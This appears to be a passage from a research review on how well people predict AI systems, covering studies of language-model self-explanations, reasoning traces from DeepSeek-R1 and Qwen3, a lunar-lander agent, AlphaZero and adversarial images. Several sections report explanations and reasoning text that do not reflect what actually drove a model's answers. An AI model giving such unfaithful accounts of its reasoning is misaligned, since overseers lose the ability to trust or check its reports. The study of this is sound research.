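A language model then reads this explanation and writes related questions whose answers should follow from it, such as "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" A person reads GPT-4's answer and explanation and predicts how GPT-4 will answer each related question. For pork belly, the person predicts "yes", but GPT-4 answers "no" when the experimenters ask it. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it leads the person to a wrong prediction.

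The person has to follow the explanation even when it is wrong. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, the person should infer that the model will answer that pigs can use them too. If the explanation doesn't settle the related question, the person makes no prediction and the question is excluded.

The test produces two scores, precision and generality. The table extends the example. Its first row comes from the paper, and the other rows are invented.

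| Related question | Person's inference | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni pizza in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes |
| Is bacon a popular breakfast in Morocco? | No | No |
| Is it hard to find couscous in Casablanca? | None possible | Not counted |

Precision is the share of inferences that match the model's answers, here two out of three, or 67%. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions that remain. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words in the pair, ignoring words like "is" and "to". The pork belly and pizza questions share "hard", "find" and "Casablanca" out of seven distinct words, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. The bacon question shares no counted words with either. The average over the three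 pairs is 0.14, so generality is 0.86. An explanation that supported inferences only about near-copies of the original question would have generality close to zero.

The experiment tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, people made the inferences. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations. For GPT-4, it was 81% with chains of thought and 84% with post-hoc explanations, so writing the reasoning before the answer brought no clear benefit. On the second task, choosing the more helpful of two replies to a post, precision ranged from 85% to 93%. However, GPT-4 made the inferences on this task instead of people, so it was predicting its own choices when the explanations were its own.

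People also rated how plausible each explanation was. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Each explanation had only about six usable follow-up questions, so its precision score was noisy. Noise weakens correlations, but it is unlikely to have hidden a strong link completely. Developers who train models to write explanations that people like should not expect those explanations to help people predict the model's behaviour any better.

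It is harder to say whether 80% precision is good, because nobody made the same predictions without the explanations. The two models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were equally hard, someone who knew the facts and always predicted the right answer would also have scored about 76%. Readers clearly learned something from the explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the experimenters made a model justify the answer it had rejected. But they may have learned little that they couldn't have worked out from general knowledge.

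### A small gain in accuracy and a large gain in confidence

In January 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* made the missing comparison between predictions with and without explanations. Its 28 volunteers, all university students, saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Later they did this again while also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

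The study also varied how the follow-up questions came about. Three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B) each wrote one set. Four further sets came from edits based on pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what speakers convey:

- **Scalar adjustment** swaps a word for a stronger or weaker one, so "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- **Lexical substitution** replaces the key term with a close relative, such as a synonym.
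- **Contextualisation** adds one or two relevant facts to the question.
- **A presupposition flip** adds an imaginary condition meant to reverse the answer. A question about whether Mount Fuji's peak would rise above the Sea of Japan, for example, gains the condition that sea level is 4,000 metres higher.

Two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, made the same kind of prediction on a larger set of questions. The table compares people with GPT-4.1, using its results for GPT-4's chains of thought. Each cell gives the figure without explanations, then with them.

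| Follow-up questions | People's accuracy | Share GPT-4.1 was willing to answer | GPT-4.1's accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% → 54% | 59% → 80% | 83% → 87% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% → 47% | 77% → 92% | 86% → 88% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% → 58% | 71% → 90% | 85% → 87% |
| Presupposition flip | 36% → 40% | 64% → 88% | 83% → 81% |
| Contextualisation | 76% → 82% | 96% → 97% | 85% → 86% |
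| Lexical substitution | 76% → 80% | 43% → 57% | 82% → 86% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% → 84% | 39% → 66% | 84% → 85% |

Overall, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions of each kind, that is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to luck or practice. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The paper concludes that explanations help people anticipate the model, but its figures are better evidence that explanations make people more confident in their predictions.

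Even without explanations, people seem to have predicted slightly better than if they had always guessed that the model would repeat its first answer. That rule would have scored about 54%, because that is how often the models repeated their first answer over the full set of follow-up questions. However, people did worse than chance on presupposition flips. One participant noted that the explanation depended on conditions that the follow-up had changed, so it was unclear what GPT-4 would now say.

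The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that the answer to the follow-up question also depended on. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible American pupils free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to work out that GPT-4 would say few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other participants guessed correctly at first, then changed their minds because of a vivid detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

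The language models appeared to gain much more. Averaged over all the explanations and question types, accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But people had to guess, while the models could decline to answer, which was scored as an error. Explanations mostly reduced how often the models declined. On the questions that GPT-4 wrote, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy with chains of thought rose from 48% to 81%. If the questions it declined were scored as coin flips, its accuracy would have risen from 69% to 85%, about half the gain. The same correction reduces GPT-4.1's gain on these questions from 15 points to 7. Both corrected gains are still larger than the one point that people gained.

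The language models' yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, by contrast, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But those people applied strict rules about what the explanation implied, and could decline to predict. A language model may be able to reproduce such rule-based judgments even if it can't stand in for people who are guessing.

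People's accuracy also differs greatly between the two experiments. In 2023 it was about 80% on questions that language models had written, and in 2026, even with explanations, it was between 47% and 58%. Part of the difference comes from the 41% of questions that the earlier experiment dropped. If people had guessed those at random, accuracy in 2023 would have been about 68%. The earlier annotators had also passed a qualifying exam. The experiments also differed in how the questions were written. In 2023 the model that wrote them was given the explanation and aimed for questions that the explanation would settle. The 2026 prompt apparently included only the first question and its yes-or-no answer, so the explanations may have been less relevant to the new questions and therefore less helpful.

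### Stronger results with language models as the readers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results for self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as readers. Each reader saw one case and the tested model's decision, then predicted that model's decision on a second case, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

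The second case came from the same real dataset and differed from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Mayne and colleagues chose this design because they considered the follow-up questions in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* an unfair test of the explanations. In one question, a model's explanation said that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1, and the reader had to predict whether the model would say that a pea balances a dollar bill. The answer depends on the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation had no need to include.

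Explanations raised the readers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because accuracy without explanations was often already high, Mayne and colleagues also divided the gain by the largest gain possible. For example, a rise from 80% to 86% is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%. On this measure, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They were largest for predictions about diabetes and smallest for moral dilemmas.

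Mayne and colleagues also tested whether these gains depended on information the model had about itself. They replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Readers still did better than with no explanation, but slightly less well than with the original. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models, and by less for the other families. The difference was consistent, which is some evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. But it was small, since explanations from another model gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

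Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations also misled all five readers into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car could kill four men by going straight or four women by swerving. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. Its explanation was that one should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

These results may not carry over to human readers, because language models bring different knowledge to the task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* had language models predict the labels that small text classifiers would assign. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test items, so always giving the true label would have scored 50%. The language models scored over 70% on several datasets when told only the task and the names of the labels. To do so, they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's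 errors without seeing any of its outputs. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring how much explanations improve predictions over those made without them. Their study doesn't show whether a person could extract the same information from the same text, and the January 2026 experiment gives little reason to assume so. However, that experiment used explanations from the much older GPT-4, so people could do better with explanations from the newer models.

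### Which step did the model rely on?

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out steps before they answer. Many people read these steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier steps a given step depended on.

The researchers took 30 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school mathematics problems. To find which sentences depended on which, they deleted one sentence, kept the rest, and had the model generate a later sentence again with randomness switched off. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. They then gave 80 university graduates 50 multiple-choice questions. Each offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the later sentence's meaning when deleted.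 Participants also saw how the later sentence would begin after that deletion.

One problem concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Partway through its reasoning, the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced this one, and so the right answer, was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead considered what it should find first. The sentence that restates the problem and mentions the 60 metres is a more obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference.

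Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, and nobody reached 50%. None of technical background, frequent use of AI tools, or more time spent on a question improved accuracy. At least half of the participants chose the same sentence on 25 questions, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. Participants were right on 38% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1 and 21% of those about Qwen3-32B, the latter being worse than guessing. Each of these two figures is based on only about 25 questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions and not the models.

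Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text should not be taken at face value. Their results support this for anyone who wants to follow a model's process sentence by sentence, but their definition of dependence is narrow. The problem itself also gave the 60 metres, so the model could get the figure there once the restatement was deleted. It may still have used the restatement when it was present, in which case the participants who chose it were partly right. A change in the next sentence also need not affect the result, since after the deletion the model might have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later and reached the same total. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting the effect of deleting a sentence, but not that they are unable to predict the model's final answer.

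In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability that reasoning models gave to their eventual answer after each step of reasoning. It often jumped to a high level in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left it unchanged. They could cut the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. A reader who takes a model's check of its work near the end as a reason for the answer will often be mistaken.

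Language models have trouble picking out the important steps too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured a step's importance roughly by how much it changed the model's chances of success, and found that important steps were rare. Language models trained for the task could find them reasonably well in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, but did poorly when the answer was right. So at least part of the difficulty is that the text doesn't contain all the information a reader would need.

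Reasoning text can help a model even when the text makes no sense. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems. The models still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, though they never wrote a valid derivation. According to the paper, useful reasoning may still have taken place inside the model. The result shows only that this is possible, because the models' training was unusual and DeepSeek-R1 may not work the same way.

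### Judging an answer after reading the reasoning

For most users, the more practical question is whether to believe the answer in front of them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this with DeepSeek-R1 and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. The study tests whether the reasoning helps people recognize when the model has failed. It does not test success prediction, because people saw each answer before judging it.

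There were 25 people in each of five groups. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the paper's other figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
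| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about 2, so it carried some information, though it did nothing to help people catch errors. Palod and colleagues therefore go too far in describing it as persuasive but not informative on the grounds that it made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct. Only the arguments for and against made people noticeably less likely to accept a wrong answer. With about 200 judgements per group, even the largest difference in overall accuracy, 54% versus 60%, could be due to chance.

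Participants also rated how well each kind of text helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They rated the full reasoning and its summaries lowest, although the group that saw the full reasoning tied for the highest accuracy.

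## Predicting game-playing agents and image classifiers

Game-playing programs and image classifiers usually produce no explanation in words, so people have to predict what they will do from their behavior. The experiments use small tasks with few possible outcomes, such as whether a spaceship lands or crashes, or which of four targets an agent attacks. People can do many of the same tasks, so researchers can test whether an AI system is harder to predict than a human.

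### A lunar lander flown by an AI or a person

Kandul and colleagues made this comparison in June 2022 with 119 students from universities around Zurich. They used lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags within a time limit. The AI was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It began with random moves and adjusted them over many games to land more often.

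The students first played 30 rounds and landed successfully only 10.5% of the time on average. They then watched 20 recorded landings by the AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the flight, and the student guessed whether the ship would land safely. Students got no feedback. The experimenters later drew one landing at random from each set of 20 and paid 8 Swiss francs for a correct guess. Only some students knew whether the AI or the human was flying.

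The table shows how often students guessed correctly. The overall figures follow from the others, since 60% of the recorded landings were successful.

| | AI landings | Human landings |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator named:** successes | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| **Operator named:** failures | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| **Operator named:** overall | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| **Operator hidden:** successes | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| **Operator hidden:** failures | 57.5% | 66.2% |
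| **Operator hidden:** overall | 58.2% | 65.8% |

The AI was harder to predict in every comparison. Hiding the operator's identity made little difference, so students' opinions about AI don't explain the gap. When students knew who was flying, they predicted success for about 55% of each operator's landings, so they didn't expect the AI to crash more often. But they had trouble telling the AI's good flights from its bad ones. They predicted success for 62% of the flights the AI went on to land and 46% of those it crashed, a difference of 16 points, compared with 36 points for the human operator.

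Kandul and colleagues attribute this to how each operator flew. People usually try to steady the ship over the middle of the screen and then lower it between the flags. The AI tended to land outside the flags and then slide along the ground until it was between them, although nobody had trained it to do so. A student who had spent 30 rounds trying to steady the ship presumably had little idea what a promising slide looks like halfway through.

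The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the flying style separately from the operator. Including a second AI that flew like a person would have tested it well. The students also got no feedback, so the result concerns people who are new to a system. Feedback improved predictions of success by 13 points in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, and it might also have helped the students learn what a good slide looks like.

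Students watched at least half of each of the AI's flights, but their predictions were slightly less accurate than if they had always guessed "success", which would have been right 60% of the time. They had no way of knowing that figure, and their own attempts would have suggested a much lower one.

### Why the success rates match, and why people are the yardstick

A well-trained AI would normally land far more often than a person. Someone who always guessed "success" would then be right more often about the AI, which could make the AI seem easier to predict. To prevent this, Kandul and colleagues adapted the task so that both succeeded equally often.

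Matching the rates removes this problem, but it also means the experiment can't show which operator an employer should choose. Kandul and colleagues accept that a more capable AI may be worth using even if it is less predictable. They also note that supervisors of an AI that rarely fails will concentrate on spotting failures, whereas the students in their experiment earned the same for predicting a success as for predicting a crash.

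The study compared the AI with a person because researchers had no agreed standard for how predictable an AI should be. Organisations are used to having people supervise other people. If an AI is harder to predict than a person who does the same job equally well, it will be harder to supervise, and those organisations have reason to look for a remedy. The comparison also allows for the difficulty of the task. An accuracy of 58% could simply mean that nobody can foresee a landing from half a flight, but the students reached 68% when predicting the human operator, which shows that they could do better when the flying was familiar.

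However, matching the predictability of a person may be a low standard. The students' accuracy on the human operator was only about 6 to 8 points higher than if they had always guessed "success", which is too small an improvement to rely on for preventing crashes. The result also depends on which person the AI is compared with, since an erratic beginner might be harder to predict than the AI.

At the end, students estimated how many of their guesses had been right for each operator, and earned a small bonus for being close. They didn't notice that the AI had been harder to predict. On average, their estimates were about right for the AI and slightly too low for the person. Kandul and colleagues worry that people who are unaware of such a gap will see no need to reduce it.

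Students who played the game better were no better at predicting either operator, but they thought they were. For each 10-percentage-point increase in students' own landing rates, their estimates of their prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points, while their actual accuracy hardly changed. Most students' landing rates were close to zero, so the study provides little evidence about expert pilots. But it suggests that a little practice at a task is a poor way to prepare someone to supervise an AI that does the task differently.

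### Predicting an agent's next move

Students in the lander experiment had to predict only whether the AI would succeed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) asked people to predict what an agent would do next. The 124 participants were Oregon State University students who had never taken a course in AI, though 78% had at least ten hours of experience with strategy games. The agent had to attack one of four objects on a map, such as an enemy tank or fort. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

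The experimenters built this game because commercial ones offer too many choices. By one estimate, StarCraft II, a popular strategy game, has about 10²⁶ possible actions. In earlier studies of such games, people paid attention to different decisions, which made their predictions hard to compare.

At each of 14 decisions, participants saw the map, predicted the agent's target and gave a reason, then saw what the agent did. One group got no explanation of the agent's choice. A second group also saw maps of which objects had most influenced the agent, a third saw bar charts that broke down the agent's estimated score for each target, and a fourth saw both. Because participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation, the explanation could not reveal the agent's choice in advance.

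Accuracy depended heavily on whether the agent did what seemed natural to participants. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanations were right. On others, every group scored no better than the 25% expected from random guessing. In one of these, the agent chose between similar enemies and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. In another case, 77% of participants expected the agent to attack a weak enemy tank that was threatening an ally, but it attacked an enemy fort elsewhere.

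Participants showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions. Explanations helped in some cases and hurt in others. For three decisions, the people who saw both kinds of explanation were the least accurate and those who saw none were the most accurate. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People without explanations guessed this, while some who had seen both kinds tried to consider every factor.

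Yet when participants described how the agent worked at the end, the group that had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that had seen none (p = 0.005). Eight people, all of whom had seen the bar charts, noticed a flaw in the agent. It predicted that it would lose points for harming allies when it was attacking enemies, because during training it had sometimes picked targets at random and hit allies by accident. So participants learned something true about the agent from the explanations, but this didn't reliably help them predict its next move.

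Anderson and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for more complex games, and that 14 decisions may be too few for people to learn from. They also had no human player for comparison, so some of the low scores may reflect how hard it is to predict any player's choice in those positions.

### Can people learn a superhuman program's moves?

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, whereas the lander AI was no better than the person it was compared with. The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

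First, each grandmaster tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 difficult positions. The researchers then showed them the moves AlphaZero chose in those positions, along with the lines of play it predicted. Finally, the grandmasters tried new positions that required the same kinds of ideas, though nobody told them what the ideas were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

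| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first positions, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king so much that White could later give up its queen and still have the better game. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of the four positions based on it before seeing AlphaZero's play, and two of four new ones afterwards.

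The grandmasters were looking for good moves and were not asked to guess AlphaZero's. But to the extent that AlphaZero plays the best moves, the two tasks have the same answer, so the experiment also tests prediction. If all the answers were independent, an overall improvement this large would happen by luck about one time in fifty. The evidence for each individual is much weaker, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one position.

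The figures also depend on how the researchers chose the positions. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, so the puzzles were unusually difficult. In these positions they searched AlphaZero's internal activity for what they call concepts, patterns that go with a particular plan. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A further test removed 27% of the rest because they didn't seem new enough compared with human play, leaving fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates. Even among the 13 concepts that the grandmasters studied, scores improved on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

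The study also lacked a comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games, or none at all. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them the particular ideas. They think this is less likely with such experienced players, who routinely look for unusual moves. They did run a comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions, but that doesn't establish what the grandmasters learned.

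The experiment suggests that people can learn to match some of a superhuman system's moves from a few examples. This bears on the argument that an observer can foresee a stronger player's win but not its moves. The grandmasters came to match more of AlphaZero's choices while remaining far weaker players, so a large gap in skill doesn't make every move unpredictable. But they were among the best players in the world, and an ordinary player might learn nothing from the same examples. The grandmasters also studied ideas selected for being teachable, and they still missed more than half of the moves.

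### The dispute over adversarial images

In their review of earlier work, Kandul and colleagues contrasted people's poor predictions in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game with their good predictions of image classifiers, citing Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) for the second finding. Adversarial images are pictures designed to make a classifier go wrong. Some look like abstract patterns, but a classifier confidently labels them as bagels or baseballs. Others are ordinary photographs with small changes that make the classifier label, say, a daisy as a jaguar.

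Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had given these images surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels. In the first of eight experiments, people saw 48 abstract patterns and chose between two labels for each, one given by AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and one taken at random from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be "a surprisingly reliable guide" to what classifiers will do, even when the classifiers are wrong.

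For most of the other experiments, they reported the percentage of people who did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data to work out how often people were right. The table gives both measures for seven of the experiments.

| Images and choice of answers | People who beat chance | Average accuracy | Chance |
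|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: all 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static: eight options | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs altered in one corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
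| Altered 3D objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures can give very different impressions. With 48 labels to choose from, a person beat chance by matching AlexNet on two of the 48 images. People guessing at random would have scored about 45% on the first measure, because Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those who got exactly one right. In the experiment in the table and another that used the same labels, none of the 335 people matched AlexNet on half of the images. Zhou and Firestone's method is a reasonable way to test whether people do better than chance, but average accuracy is the relevant figure for anyone who wants to rely on people's predictions.

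In another experiment, Zhou and Firestone asked people what each picture was, without mentioning a machine. These people agreed with AlexNet 10.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who tried to "think like a machine" and predict its answers. The people making predictions evidently had no extra knowledge of how AlexNet worked and relied on what the pictures looked like to them.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments to test how much the results depended on the available answers. One of the patterns, which AlexNet labels a volcano, contains a bright orange curve. With random alternatives, "volcano" might be the only option that suggests something orange and curved. They instead offered a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which share those features. Across ten images with alternatives chosen this way, and four options each, people chose the classifier's label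 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Another group, given random alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection, so in one experiment they used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative. Dujmović and colleagues reply that AlexNet usually assigned over 99% confidence to its first choice, so its second choice was not necessarily hard for a person to rule out.

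The choice of image also mattered. Dujmović and colleagues took two patterns for each of ten labels, one that people found easy to match with the label and one they found hard. Accuracy was well above chance on the easy patterns and significantly below chance on the hard ones, although the same method produced both. In Zhou and Firestone's original set, a few images account for much of the agreement, such as the "chain-link fence", which does look like one. On 21 of the 48 images, people did no better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues also found other types of adversarial image for which overall agreement fell to chance.

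They picked the difficult answers and images to make the task hard, so their lowest scores are no more representative than Zhou and Firestone's highest. But AlexNet chose among 1,000 labels. The 10% accuracy with 48 labels is the result in the table that comes closest to that task, and it probably still overstates how well people would do. People can do better than chance, as Zhou and Firestone claimed, but someone who used intuition to predict AlexNet's labels for these patterns would usually be wrong. Zhou and Firestone fairly point out that the options are sometimes limited in practice. For example, a person predicting how a car will misread a speed-limit sign that someone has tampered with need consider only a few numbers.

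Both papers are mainly about whether classifiers see images as people do, and some evidence on that question isn't about prediction. For example, Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see anything in images with tiny changes spread over every pixel. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later found that subtle changes designed to mislead classifiers also affect human perception. But a change can influence what people see without letting them predict the classifier's label.

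### From closed tasks to general systems

The scores in these experiments depend on how many answers people could choose from. People's accuracy on the same patterns fell from 74% with two labels to 10% with 48. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares Anderson and colleagues' data with results from a game that has 144 possible actions, where a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. A general system such as a chatbot has no fixed list of answers, so someone predicting its reply must first think of the possible replies. None of these experiments tested whether people can do this. Unlike the lander, which could only land or crash, a chatbot can also fail in ways that nobody has thought to ask about.

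The lander result shows that an AI can be as successful as a person and still be harder to predict, and that people may not notice. This general finding is more likely to apply to other systems than the specific numbers are. A buyer who knows only that an AI matches human performance therefore can't assume that staff will predict its failures as well as they predict a colleague's.

The gap could be larger or smaller for a language model. The lander AI learned by trial and error, without human examples, and came to fly in a way that people don't. Language models learn largely from human writing, so their approach to a problem may be more familiar. But their familiar style may also lead people to expect human strengths and weaknesses that the models lack. Researchers could investigate this with Kandul and colleagues' design by choosing problems that a model and a person solve equally often,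 then asking observers to predict which ones each will get right.

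## Predicting whether a language model will get a task right

Anyone deciding whether to give a task to a language model has to predict, at least roughly, whether the model will succeed. Unlike Palod and colleagues' participants, they have no answer to check, only the task and whatever they know about the model. A doctor might spot every bad answer a chatbot gives about medicine and still be unable to predict which questions it will get wrong.

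### Predictions about ChatGPT and school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, compared people's predictions of how well ChatGPT and other people would do on the same problems. They suspected that people engage in human projection, assuming that whatever is hard for people is also hard for an AI system.

One study used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics. Most were for fourth or eighth grade, and 13% were for high school. The study defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults recruited online who got it wrong. On average, people solved 67% of the problems. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) solved 82%, and its success was almost unrelated to human difficulty. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every difficulty level, including those that nearly everybody solved.

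In December 2023, 222 participants predicted how well a randomly chosen person had done on a set of problems, and 911 others predicted how well ChatGPT had done. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and gave the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate predictions.

| | Another person | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
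| Actual success rate | 67% | 82% |
| Average prediction | 64% | 80% |
| Prediction for the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Prediction for the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change in prediction per point of human difficulty | −0.65 | −0.32 |

Suppose 20% of people fail one problem and 60% fail another. Participants would put another person's chance of solving the second problem 26 percentage points lower than the first, and ChatGPT's about 13 points lower. ChatGPT was actually about equally likely to solve either problem.

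The average prediction for ChatGPT was only two percentage points below its actual success rate. But people were poor at telling which problems it would solve, because they based their predictions largely on a feature of the problems that was unrelated to its success. They were also often far too confident, and 43% of their predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100%. Many of these must have been wrong, since ChatGPT failed problems at every level of difficulty.

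The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as the slope for people, which might mean that participants only partly assumed that ChatGPT finds the same tasks difficult as people do. They may also have started with a higher opinion of its ability. Among participants who predicted other people's performance, the most optimistic tenth had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux take this to suggest that the gap comes partly from a belief that machines are better at mathematics.

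They do not call human projection a bias. Most users know little about how a model works or what its training data contained, so it is reasonable for them to start from how well people would do. The participants also had not seen any earlier results from ChatGPT on these problems. Their predictions about GPT-3.5 were wrong, but getting them right would have taken unusual knowledge.

### When reasoning about ability misleads

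Dreyfuss and Raux explain these predictions with what they call the ability model. It resembles the statistical models that test designers use to grade pupils. The observer believes that a solver has a single level of ability, θ, and that each problem has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that a success on a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. (The paper's formal condition for failures has its inequality the wrong way round. As printed, it would make failures on hard problems the more telling ones.)

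In an invented example, an observer thinks a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong solver gets 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 70% and 20%. The observer sees one result and predicts the solver's success on a new hard problem.

| Result observed | Chance that the solver is strong | Predicted success on a new hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
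| Failure on an easy problem | 14% | 26% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Success on an easy problem | 58% | 43% |
| Success on a hard problem | 75% | 50% |

Strong solvers fail 5% of easy problems and weak solvers fail 30%, so a failure on an easy problem is six times as likely to come from a weak solver. The chance that the solver is strong is therefore about 14%, and the predicted chance of solving the hard problem is 0.14 × 60% + 0.86 × 20%, or about 26%.

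This reasoning is sensible for a pupil, but it would mislead an observer about an AI system that gets 82% of problems right regardless of how hard people find them. The correct prediction for that system is 82% in every row. It would fail nearly one easy problem in five, and each time the observer would wrongly conclude that it is hopeless at hard ones. After a success on a hard problem, the observer would raise the prediction for an easy one from 82.5% to 89%, which is too high. Dreyfuss and Raux found both errors in their participants, who underestimated ChatGPT on hard problems and overestimated it on easy ones.

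Projection can be partial. In the model, an observer's estimate of a task's difficulty for the AI is λ times its difficulty for humans plus (1 − λ) times its real difficulty for the AI. The observer relies on human difficulty alone when λ = 1 and does not project at all when λ = 0. Dreyfuss and Raux derive λ by assuming that the observer combines a vague impression of the task's difficulty for the AI with a prior guess based on human difficulty. If the variance of the error in the impression is s² and the variance of the prior guess is h², then λ = s²/(s² + h²), so a vaguer impression makes the observer rely more on human difficulty.

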